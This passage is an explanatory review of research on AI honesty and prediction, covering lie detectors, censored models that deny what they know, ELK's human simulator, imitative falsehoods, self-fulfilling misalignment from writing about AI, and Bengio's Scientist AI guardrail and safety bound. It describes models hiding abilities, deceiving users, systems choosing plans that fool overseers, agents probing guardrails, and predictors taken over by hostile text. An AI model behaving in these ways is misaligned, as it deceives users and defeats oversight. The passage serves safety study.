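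Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature of the text stands out more than truth. They gave a model a right and a wrong solution to each math problem, and added a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, including methods that learn from correct labels on easier tasks. Adding extra punctuation instead usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by correctness. Without correct labels, an engineer using these methods would have no way to notice such a failure.

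### Models that deny what they know

In other experiments, models have the relevant information but have been trained to say something else. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. The researchers asked 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Training on unrelated examples of honesty made the models more truthful, but no technique removed every falsehood. The models could also identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could.

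Anthropic found something similar in 32 deliberately dishonest models, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. Honesty training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65 percent.

Detectors do worse on kinds of lie they were not trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, including models that hid their abilities and models that changed their answers to please a user. They trained models to detect half of the lie types. Training raised the AUC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but the AUC on the other half reached only 0.70 to 0.75.

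A much larger model reached 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it about the lies. But models did better when asked whether another AI had lied, which suggests that they were judging the conversation, not inspecting themselves. The result is therefore of limited use for the vault, where someone watching perfect footage has nothing suspicious to judge.

Hopkins and colleagues also doubt that every one of their examples was a lie. A model may choose an answer because of a marker next to it, then explain the choice by citing the content of the question. If the part of the network that writes the explanation has no access to the real cause, the model is not concealing anything.

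Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, addressed this doubt by training 13 models whose written reasoning revealed what they believed. One of them treated every user as a woman. It used the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, and its reasoning attributed this to the user's sex. When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's sex.

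The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt had told a model to lie, detectors based on internal activity or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A detector that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Using a detector during training is also risky. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that it can make models either honest or evasive.

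Harris and colleagues tried to fix the human simulator problem directly by telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator was. The model saw a simple addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. In one version, the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a description it had not seen in training.

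Models trained with the descriptions had a false agreement rate of 21.6 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without them, and their accuracy was 73.8 percent, compared with 51.5 percent. However, three of the nine training runs failed, and the problems were only one-digit sums. In the vault, a model might take "a perfectly reliable evaluator" to mean a very careful person watching the footage. This is the same better viewer that made the first repair fail.

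### Whether the human simulator misleads

When the thief uses a perfect picture, the human simulator says the diamond is there although it is gone. In one sense its prediction is correct, because it was trained only to match what people say, and people would say the diamond is there. The labels were a fixed record, so training was consequence-invariant. The human simulator would give the same answer if nobody were going to act on it, so it doesn't meet Ward and colleagues' test for intentional deception. On this view, the engineers mistook an accurate model of their own judgment for a model of the vault.

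But the user asked about the diamond, not about what people would believe. Suppose someone asks an expert whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and the expert says yes because most people would think so. The expert may be right about most people, but left out the words "most people would think," which would have made the answer true.

The human simulator also fails in exactly the cases where users need help and for which the engineers added the reporter. Suppose a thief fools viewers with a perfect picture of the diamond on ten of 1,000 nights. The human simulator correctly predicts what viewers would conclude on all 1,000 nights, but its answer is right about the diamond on only 990, the same nights on which viewers would be right without a reporter.

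The verdict therefore depends on which question the output answers. "A viewer would conclude that the diamond is in the vault" is correct but nearly useless, whereas the same computation produces a misleading output if the screen shows "The diamond is in the vault". Training can't determine which question the reporter answers, because both had the same answer in every labelled case. The engineers settle it for the user by presenting the output as a report on the diamond.

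Asking the reporter which question it is answering would not help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks such a model whether it is now completely honest. The model outputs "yes" because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

The human simulator's output is misleading but not functionally deceptive, because nothing selects it for causing a false belief. It can become part of a deceptive system when the vault uses the reporter to choose its actions. Suppose one plan protects the diamond but looks alarming enough that the chance of viewers concluding the diamond is safe is only 95 percent. Another plan loses the diamond but covers the lens with a perfect picture of it, which raises that chance to 99.9 percent. A search guided by the human simulator picks the second plan because it would fool people. The vault system as a whole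 is then functionally deceptive, even though its predictor correctly predicts the footage and its reporter correctly predicts what viewers would conclude. With a direct translator, the search would reject the second plan, because the reporter would answer that the diamond is gone.

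## Language models that continue text written by people

A language model learns to predict what people write about almost anything, much as the reporter in the vault learned to predict what viewers would say about a diamond. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet, to predict the next *token*, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Training uses the logarithmic score to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

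A single sentence gives a language model several prediction tasks. *Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay published under a pseudonym, uses the example "The answer is a question", in which the model has to predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on to the end of the sentence.

To produce new text, software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop is not part of training, during which the model only predicts text that already exists. Training is therefore consequence-invariant.

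### Base models and assistants

A model with only this training is called a base model, and it is the closest existing thing to a pure predictor. We still can't be sure what such a network has learned. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list nine things a powerful base model might be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to an agent that seeks power and only pretends to predict. They think an actual predictor is more likely than a deceptive agent, partly because prediction is a simple objective.

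Developers trained the assistants and agents that people used in 2026 beyond the base model, often with rewards. In one common method, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If people prefer a false answer because they find it convincing, training rewards the model for producing a false belief. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Pretraining* that leading developers now also commonly use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Both kinds of reward restore the second step of the argument about deception, so an assistant's lies or cheating are not evidence about what pure prediction produces.

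*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that some people confuse levels of description when they object that assistants are still next-token predictors with extra layers on top. It says that at the level where the label fits an AI, it also fits a human brain predicting its next sensation. Deception depends on why training favored a token. An assistant still outputs one token at a time, but training may have favored some tokens for what they achieved.

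### Repeating common mistakes

A base model can mislead by accurately predicting mistaken people. Suppose that 60 percent of texts beginning "If you smash a mirror, you will" go on to mention seven years of bad luck, and 40 percent mention broken glass. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.67. A model that assigns broken glass 99 percent averages 2.77, which is much worse. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, readers will see the superstition every time, even though 40 percent of the texts don't mention it.

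*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the training text. It contrasts them with errors such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1,241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Better prediction of the training text should remove the arithmetic error but make imitative falsehoods more common.

To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", a larger one predicted that the mirror would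 shatter, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for GPT-3 by discarding many questions that it consistently answered correctly. The test also counted "No comment" as truthful, which favored models that gave uninformative answers. However, larger models did better than smaller ones on plain factual questions in the same format, so the wording alone does not explain their false answers.

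Those models are now obsolete, and later results do not show a steady decline in truthfulness. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of the open OLMo 3 models from many points in training. They showed each copy obviously true and obviously false statements with correct labels, then asked about surprising ones, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The labelled examples fit two rules, one about what is true and one about what sounds true, much as the labels in the vault fit both the direct translator and the human simulator. The models switched back and forth between the two rules as training went on.

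Other tests showed that such switches can be abrupt. In one, the answers to a series of arithmetic problems were 1, 2 and 3, and the next problem was 68 − 60. A model that copies the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. On tests of this kind, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. Wen, Wu and colleagues suggest that shallow and general methods compete for limited space in the network and that recent training data determine which prevails. Whether a base model repeats a misconception may therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped training it.

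An imitative falsehood is misleading output but not functional deception. Training made the model more likely to repeat the superstition because people had written it, and would have done so equally if no reader ever believed it.

### Predicting a liar

Some training text comes from people who were lying or from novelists writing about liars. A model has to predict the lies to continue such text well.

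Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a criminal prompting a base model to play a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A convincing dealer would lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. To play the dealer convincingly, the model has to keep track of what each buyer knows and produce lies that would work on them, as a real swindler does.

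*Simulators* distinguishes the simulator, which is the model, from the simulacra, which are the characters it produces. The laws of physics govern a person's movements without having the person's goals, and a model can likewise continue a character's speech without having the character's goals. It could just as easily continue the speech of a character who wanted the opposite, or write a scene in which the first character's plan fails. In principle, a good enough predictor can simulate agents with any goal, which janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis. On this view, when a character lies, the deceiver is the character rather than the model, and that character lasts only as long as the scene.

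Janus also considers the suggestion that the model is itself an agent whose only goal is to predict well. We would expect such an agent to resist being shut down and to try to make its text easier to predict. Janus had seen no sign of such behavior in base models and points out that nothing in their training would encourage it.

Shanahan and colleagues likewise argue that a base model has no true voice behind its characters. They describe a game in which the model claims to have thought of an object and a player tries to guess it. When the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. The model had never chosen the object it seemed to be keeping secret.

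They propose ways of telling different kinds of falsehood apart by behavior:

- If the model is making something up, its answer varies widely when the user asks for it again.
- If its information is out of date, the answer stays much the same. A model trained before the 2022 World Cup final would keep naming France as champions.
- If it is playing a liar, the answer may also stay the same within one conversation, but it changes with what the listener knows. An investigator could expose the dealer by posing as each buyer in turn.

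The third test closely resembles Ward and colleagues' test for intentional deception. The simulated dealer would say something else to a buyer who already knew the car's age, so the model running with the criminal's prompt could pass that test. But training never rewarded the base model for making a sale. That aim came from the prompt, and the person who wrote it is deliberately deceiving the buyer. Shanahan and colleagues point out that this is little comfort to someone who has sent money to a real bank account.

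### Whether the predictor is more than its characters

Some AI safety researchers think that describing language models as imitators or simulators understates what prediction requires. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who writes "10,403 = 101 × 103" can choose the two primes first and multiply them, but a model that has seen only "10,403 =" must factor the number to predict what comes next. Similarly, a model must work out which mistake a person will make, while the person makes it without having to predict it. On this view, a model could become more capable than any character it simulates, just as an actor who plays a fool convincingly need not be foolish. There is also little reason, on this view, to expect the model to think like a human.

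Others accept that predicting text can require more than human intelligence, but they argue that a task's difficulty is weak evidence of what a network of limited size will learn from it. The easiest way to predict a systematic human error may be to reproduce the reasoning that leads to it, and many random errors are not worth the capacity needed to predict them. They also see no conflict between calling a model a predictor and calling it a simulator, since a predictor becomes a simulator once software repeatedly draws tokens from it.

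A predictor can be more capable than its characters without having aims of its own. But whether it is more capable affects how much people can learn from a character's behavior. If a model plays an honest but ignorant clerk, its answers may be wrong even though the model has the correct information. If it plays a liar, the lies may be more convincing than any that the people in its training data could have written.

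Evidence is mixed on how well models infer who a character is. Wen, Wu and colleagues gave models about a hundred separate facts about a historical figure, each too general to identify anyone. When the facts described Hitler, the 32-billion-parameter model named him about 90 percent of the time in the later part of training. But its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20 and 95 percent from one saved copy of the model to the next. A model can therefore identify a character without reliably connecting that character to other facts.

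### A document from the future

The most likely author of a text may also be another AI system. Hubinger and colleagues consider a user who wants a powerful predictor to help with research. The user gives it the heading of a paper, dated some years in the future, that solves the problem of making AI safe, and asks it to continue. The predictor has to infer what kind of world would contain such a paper and who or what would have written it.

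Asking a language model for something more impressive can make it more likely to predict that the author is an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from strong human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022.

The same inference can lead a predictor to conclude that a hostile AI probably wrote the text. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI is already operating in secret, and a 50 percent chance that such an AI would publish an apparent solution to win people's trust. If people alone would have a 1 in 10 chance of publishing a solution by the date on the paper, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it is only 0.5 percent. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability rises to 83 percent. In that case, an accurate predictor would probably write what a hostile AI would write to manipulate its readers.

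The predictor can produce deceptive text without having aims of its own or being as capable as the AI it is predicting. A person trying their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write would also be a dangerous source of advice. The predictor's training did not reward misleading the user, but the text contains a deception designed by an author that exists only in the predicted world. A user who followed the text's advice could be harmed as badly as if that author were real.

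### Keeping other AIs out of the prediction

One remedy is to describe a world where advanced AI is unlikely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But a prompt can contain only observations, such as news reports of the disaster, and a sufficiently capable AI could have faked them. So the 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden AI in the example above remains. If the prompt describes events much less likely than that, a hidden AI that faked them becomes the more likely explanation.

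Hubinger and colleagues discuss several other remedies and find a weakness in each.

| Remedy | Weak point |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful answers take this form, and the checker may have flaws |
| Train only on text from before advanced AI | The model loses useful data and can't draw on later events |
| Describe a world where developers use safe methods to build AI | The user must already have a good idea of which methods are safe |
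| Ask the model which prompts are safe | A predicted AI might write the answer |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may slip through, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
| Split the work into many short, more plausible predictions | Small risks can add up |
| Ask only for what people could plausibly write | The user gives up any ability beyond that level |

The risk from splitting work across many predictions depends on whether their chances of failure are independent. If each prediction has an independent 1 percent chance of being text by a hostile AI, a hundred predictions have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. If the chance depends on a single fact that the predictor already knows, such as whether hostile AIs exist, running more predictions adds no risk. Feeding one answer into the next prompt increases the risk, because a year's research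 that appears overnight is even less plausible as human work than the same research after a year.

The counterfactual oracle's remedy for self-fulfilling predictions, which is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer, is also less safe with language models. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a world in which nobody reads its answer is suspicious. Even if a random number generator decides when people ignore the answer, the predictor might assign substantial probability to someone having tampered with the generator. Other AI systems in the predicted world might also anticipate the answer and act on it without reading it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to ask about worlds with no powerful AI at all. They expect careful prompting to work for output that some conceivable group of people could produce, but not for anything beyond that.

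Their evidence that models predict AI authors was weak. A version of GPT-3.5 ended an article on the future of AI with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." But developers had trained that model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to mention AI. Other trials suggested that GPT-3.5 usually treated text with a future date as fiction by a present-day author. That would make it less likely to predict what a future AI would write, but also less useful for learning about the future.

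### Writing about AI becomes training data

An assistant's developers usually tell the model that it is an AI. A base model given this description continues the text by predicting how an AI character would behave, and much of what people have written about AI characters is alarming. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that models might imitate these characters.

Tice and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material. The models differed mainly in what this text contained about AI. One had the ordinary mixture. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9 percent of the web documents. Two more had the ordinary mixture plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research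 papers and stories. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these situations. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

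| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, held-out situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Ordinary mixture plus badly behaved AI | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Ordinary mixture plus well-behaved AI | 9 percent | 6 percent |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. The model trained with extra bad examples chose the bad option about as often as if it had guessed between the two options, which would give 50 percent, and the increase did not carry over to the held-out situations. The lower rates after filtering suggest that ordinary writing about AI has a harmful effect, although the researchers also changed the rest of the data by repeating other documents to replace what they removed. The good examples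 worked much better than filtering, and their effect carried over to new situations. Many of them describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, so the model also learned about the temptation.

Much of the benefit remained after further training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on the ordinary mixture. After this training, the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training could target the bad behavior more easily. Adding good examples only in the final billion tokens of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Models trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

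These models were small by 2026 standards, and the researchers trained only one of each kind. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world. The further training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, so we can't tell from these results how much of the effect would appear in a current assistant.

Tice and colleagues call the effect self-fulfilling misalignment, or self-fulfilling alignment when the examples are good. The bank forecast changed what depositors did. Here, a prediction about AI changes the AI itself:

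1. People write that AI systems will deceive their developers.
2. Developers include this writing in a training collection.
3. The model learns to predict that an AI character will deceive.
4. Developers use the model to play an AI assistant, and the assistant deceives.

The writers need not intend this, and they may never learn that their text had any effect. Later writing can also keep the effect going. Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 10 percent of situations for unrelated reasons, plus half the rate of AI misbehavior in the stories it was trained on. If that rate is 80 percent, the assistant misbehaves 50 percent of the time. If people then report this accurately and developers train the next model only on the new reports, the rate falls to 35 percent. If this process repeats, the rate falls to 27.5 percent and eventually settles at 20. The reports are then correct, but half of the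 misbehavior they describe is caused by earlier reports.

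## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no stake in outcomes

A language model learns to predict what people write, so it can learn to repeat their mistakes and play characters with goals. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would learn from much the same text but predict what is true. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025.

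In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, controls what is released. They call the predictor "disinterested" because they intend it to have no stake in the effects of its predictions. Their case consists of informal arguments and of proofs that depend on assumptions.

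### Recording who said what

Before training, software sorts every record into factual statements and communication acts. Factual statements are measurements, program outputs and proven theorems. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record establishes only that the company said so. The predictor has to estimate the probability that the product is safe, which is a separate unknown, or latent variable.

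Suppose 70 percent of such products are safe, and companies describe 98 percent of the safe ones and 90 percent of the unsafe ones as safe. If the company calls its product safe, the probability that it is safe rises only from 70 to 72 percent. If an independent laboratory passes 95 percent of safe products and 20 percent of unsafe ones, a pass raises the probability to 92 percent. A language model that had learned only how companies describe these products would call this one safe 96 percent of the time.

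A component called the Explainer suggests statements that might account for each record. When somebody claims X, one of those statements must be "X is true", so the predictor has to give X a probability, even in fields where the data contain no verified facts. Training favors probabilities that explain the records well and agree with one another. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that if many people said the Earth was flat, the predictor should conclude that they hold a false belief, because that explanation also fits everything else known about the planet.

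Users can then ask about X itself instead of what somebody would say about X. This partly addresses the problem of the diamond vault, where a reporter could pass training by predicting human answers. But most of the verified facts come from mathematics, code and measurement, so in politics or psychology the predictor might still learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say X". Bengio and colleagues consider this unlikely, because a single fact about the world can explain many people's statements at once, and a distorted meaning would fit the evidence less well. Bengio acknowledges that he can't completely rule it out and suggests testing for it.

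The target of training is the Bayesian posterior. To define it, start with a broad range of possible explanations, give simpler ones more weight, and then reweight them all by how well they predict a fixed dataset. The posterior is the resulting set of probabilities. The paper calls a predictor honest if it reports these probabilities regardless of their effect. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor or if it has too little computing power to get close to the posterior.

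### What the training may not reward

According to Bengio, earlier researchers assumed that developers would train an oracle by rewarding it for accurate predictions about the future. Such an oracle could gain by lying now if the lie led people to give it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

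Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. In Bengio and colleagues' version, the ban on rewarding or selecting a predictor for the effects of its predictions covers expected and merely desired effects as well as real ones. This forbids:

- reinforcement learning based on events that follow a released prediction;
- choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how accurate they were in use;
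- rewarding a predictor for the accuracy it is expected to have later, even if developers estimate that accuracy without releasing anything.

The rule allows the predictor to learn about consequences. Developers can train it to predict what would happen if it released a given answer, and correct it when its estimate differs from what the evidence supports, but an unwelcome consequence can't be a reason to correct it. Each training run uses a fixed dataset. If people later observe what followed a prediction, developers may add that observation to the dataset for a new run.

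Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically, using symmetry. If two futures are equally likely beforehand and nothing about the past distinguishes them, swapping them should make no difference to training. In their example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. The published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, so any forecast between 25 and 75 percent is correct. A predictor could forecast 75 percent when the marker is left of +5 and 25 percent when it is right of +5. These forecasts would all be accurate, and they would keep the marker near +5.

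A predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right can't do this. Its forecasts of a step to the right at positions 3 and −3 must add up to 100 percent, but the steering rule gives 75 percent at both. A rule that steers toward 0 would pass, because it gives 25 percent at 3 and 75 percent at −3. The symmetry rules out only some goals. The requirement applies only to the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the plain rule and the mathematical one to future work.

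### Asking what happens if an answer is released

A question about an event is ambiguous if the answer will affect that event. The scaffold removes the ambiguity by asking for the probability of the event given that a particular answer *q* goes out. A released answer is consistent, meaning that it is a fixed point, if

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)).

*Q* is the predictor's estimate, *y* is the event and *x* is the context. The "do" means that the predictor should treat the release as an outside intervention, which can change its estimates of later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. Without this distinction, the predictor might treat its own forecast of a bank run as evidence that the bank had already been in trouble.

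Each such question has only one answer for a given *q*, so the predictor does not choose among answers. The scaffold searches for values of *q* that would still match the predictor's answer after they are released.

In the newspaper example, if the predictor has learned how depositors react, the scaffold finds consistent answers for the bank at 10, 60 and 90 percent, and it has to pick one or print nothing. Its choice will influence the bank as much as the same choice by the predictor would have, but people have written down the scaffold's rule for choosing and can inspect it.

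The rule for choosing among consistent answers can have large effects, even if it ignores consequences. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm. If the designers count a bank run as harm, that rule selects the 10 percent forecast. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the least certain forecast, the rule selects 60 percent, and a run becomes six times as likely as under the first rule.

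Readers who see "10 percent" may wrongly conclude that the bank was sound all along. The newspaper could avoid this by also printing the other consistent answers and the rule. But depositors might react differently to that longer message.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a safety check called the guardrail. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if the answis released and if no answer is given. It then compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55 percent chance of working but estimates a 30 percent chance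 that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 5 percent, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds by 2.1, making the odds of harm about eight times as high.

Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20 percent if the newspaper prints nothing, and the guardrail's threshold is a 0.5 increase in log-odds. Printing a forecast of 10 percent lowers the risk, so the guardrail allows it. Printing 60 percent would raise the log-odds by 1.8, and printing 90 percent by 3.6, so the guardrail blocks both.

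Sometimes no answer is consistent, as with the intensive care patients who get extra care only if their predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release the answer closest to consistent. In this case that is exactly 70 percent, which a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would also choose, and it leaves these patients without extra care. The guardrail wouldn't help if doctors also withhold extra care when they see no prediction, because the risk is then the same whether or not the prediction is released. The hospital would do better to ask for the risk under each level of care, since nothing in this design's training rewards the predictor for misreporting the risk under the option the hospital rejects.

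### The safety bound

Even if the target of training is safe, training might produce a dangerous predictor along the way. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of this. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and choose a limit for how much its log-odds may rise. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the event by more than that limit, compared with never answering. These probabilities come from the ideal posterior, so a hazard doesn't count if nothing in the data suggests it.

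The theorem compares predictors that have nearly the same training loss, and calls each such group a loss band. The bound is

*ν*ₜ(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The left side is the probability that the predictor is dangerous at training step *t*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are still random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one in a billion networks in any band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies this share by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

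The proof is short. Suppose that at some step, training has a 30 percent chance of producing a predictor in one band and a 70 percent chance of producing one in another. Within each band, the chance that the predictor is dangerous is at most *C* × *R*, so the overall chance, a weighted average of the two, is also at most *C* × *R*. The difficult part is showing that *C* and *R* are both small.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with the predictor as its guardrail. The predictor would have to wrongly approve about 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

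*C* should be small because consequence-invariant training provides no signal that points toward the dangerous predictors. Bengio uses the game of Go to illustrate rarity. Suppose one move in a hundred is good at each turn, and a player needs about 100 good moves to win. A random player's chance of winning is then one in 10²⁰⁰. Yet some Go programs do win, because their developers rewarded winning during training. A training signal can easily overcome this kind of rarity, so the safety argument fails if a signal favoring dangerous predictors enters the training unnoticed.

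The theorem also doesn't show that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a harm has a 1 percent chance, and each of ten released answers raises its log-odds by 0.4. Every answer passes a threshold of 0.5, but if the effects add up, the chance of harm rises to about 36 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that the total stays within the limit.

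Bengio described the result to 80,000 Hours as a guarantee that the probability of such harm is "exponentially small". The paper only conjectures that *R* is small. It gives a structural argument for this but says that nobody has formally established it for specific threats.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden goals or coordinated errors. The paper leaves out several other sources of harm:

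- An honest predictor can make mistakes because it lacks data or computing power. If nobody has recorded a drug's side effect, the posterior may rate the drug as safe.
- People can misuse accurate answers, or change the guardrail to allow them.
- Developers can build an agent around the predictor by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal.
- Several predictors can influence one another's outcomes, as the simulated stock-market oracles did. The paper doesn't establish that predictors that are safe separately are also safe together.

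The omission of agents matters because Bengio intends to build one. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin raised the old criticism that an oracle is too easy to turn into an agent, and Bengio replied that the conversion is part of the plan. He warned that an agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He would therefore use one network for both and avoid optimizing the agent's choices where the guardrail is uncertain, a design the published theorem does not cover.

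### Whether the best predictor would have goals

The LessWrong forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that goals could arise even in a system that learns only from past data. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses its outputs by their effects. The post argues that the model that best predicts difficult data is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists can solve a wide range of problems and difficult data favor models that can do so.

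Some critics reply that training improves a network in small steps. A network that had only begun to choose its outputs for their effects would sometimes give a worse prediction to influence the world, and training would weaken whatever caused the error. They add that a network could just as well predict accurately in training and then, once in use, do nothing but display a paperclip. That network would get the same training score as one with goals, so proponents need a reason to expect training to produce the one with goals.

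Proponents answer that a consequentialist network would behave like an ordinary predictor while it was weak, because it couldn't yet do anything more useful. By the time it could influence the world, it might also be able to recognize training and predict accurately there, leaving no error for training to correct. The critics find it implausible that a network would develop this ability without revealing itself earlier.

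Bengio and colleagues don't claim to rule out such a network. They argue that it would have to give many misleading safety estimates to cause serious harm, whatever goes on inside it, and that such patterns are rare among predictors with the same loss. If the post is right, this assumption of rarity is the one most likely to fail. Dangerous networks might be extremely rare among random networks but common among the few that predict very well. Because *R* is the largest share in any band, a single band of excellent but dangerous predictors would make the bound useless.

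The calculation for the mental-health chatbot also depends on the errors being independent, although the theorem doesn't. One fault could cause all 10,000 errors. For example, a network might learn a lot of chemistry before it learns that releasing an answer can change what people do. It would then give the same estimate of harm with and without the release, and the guardrail would approve every answer. Training should correct this fault, because Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of training questions to be about safety, but that doesn't make the fault rare at the start.

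The paper acknowledges that its estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are can also fail if the errors that matter for harm lie in directions where the network can change a lot with little effect on its loss. It proposes testing the rarity assumption by searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow range of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

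### Self-fulfilling answers the predictor was never trained on

Other critics worry that a capable enough predictor could infer from general knowledge that giving some answers makes them true, even if its data contained no examples of this. One critic imagines a predictor that concludes a hostile AI has filled the world with texts designed to take control of any predictor that reads them. The predictor would then judge such a text to be the most likely continuation, output it, and be taken over by it. Another commenter found this scenario far-fetched.

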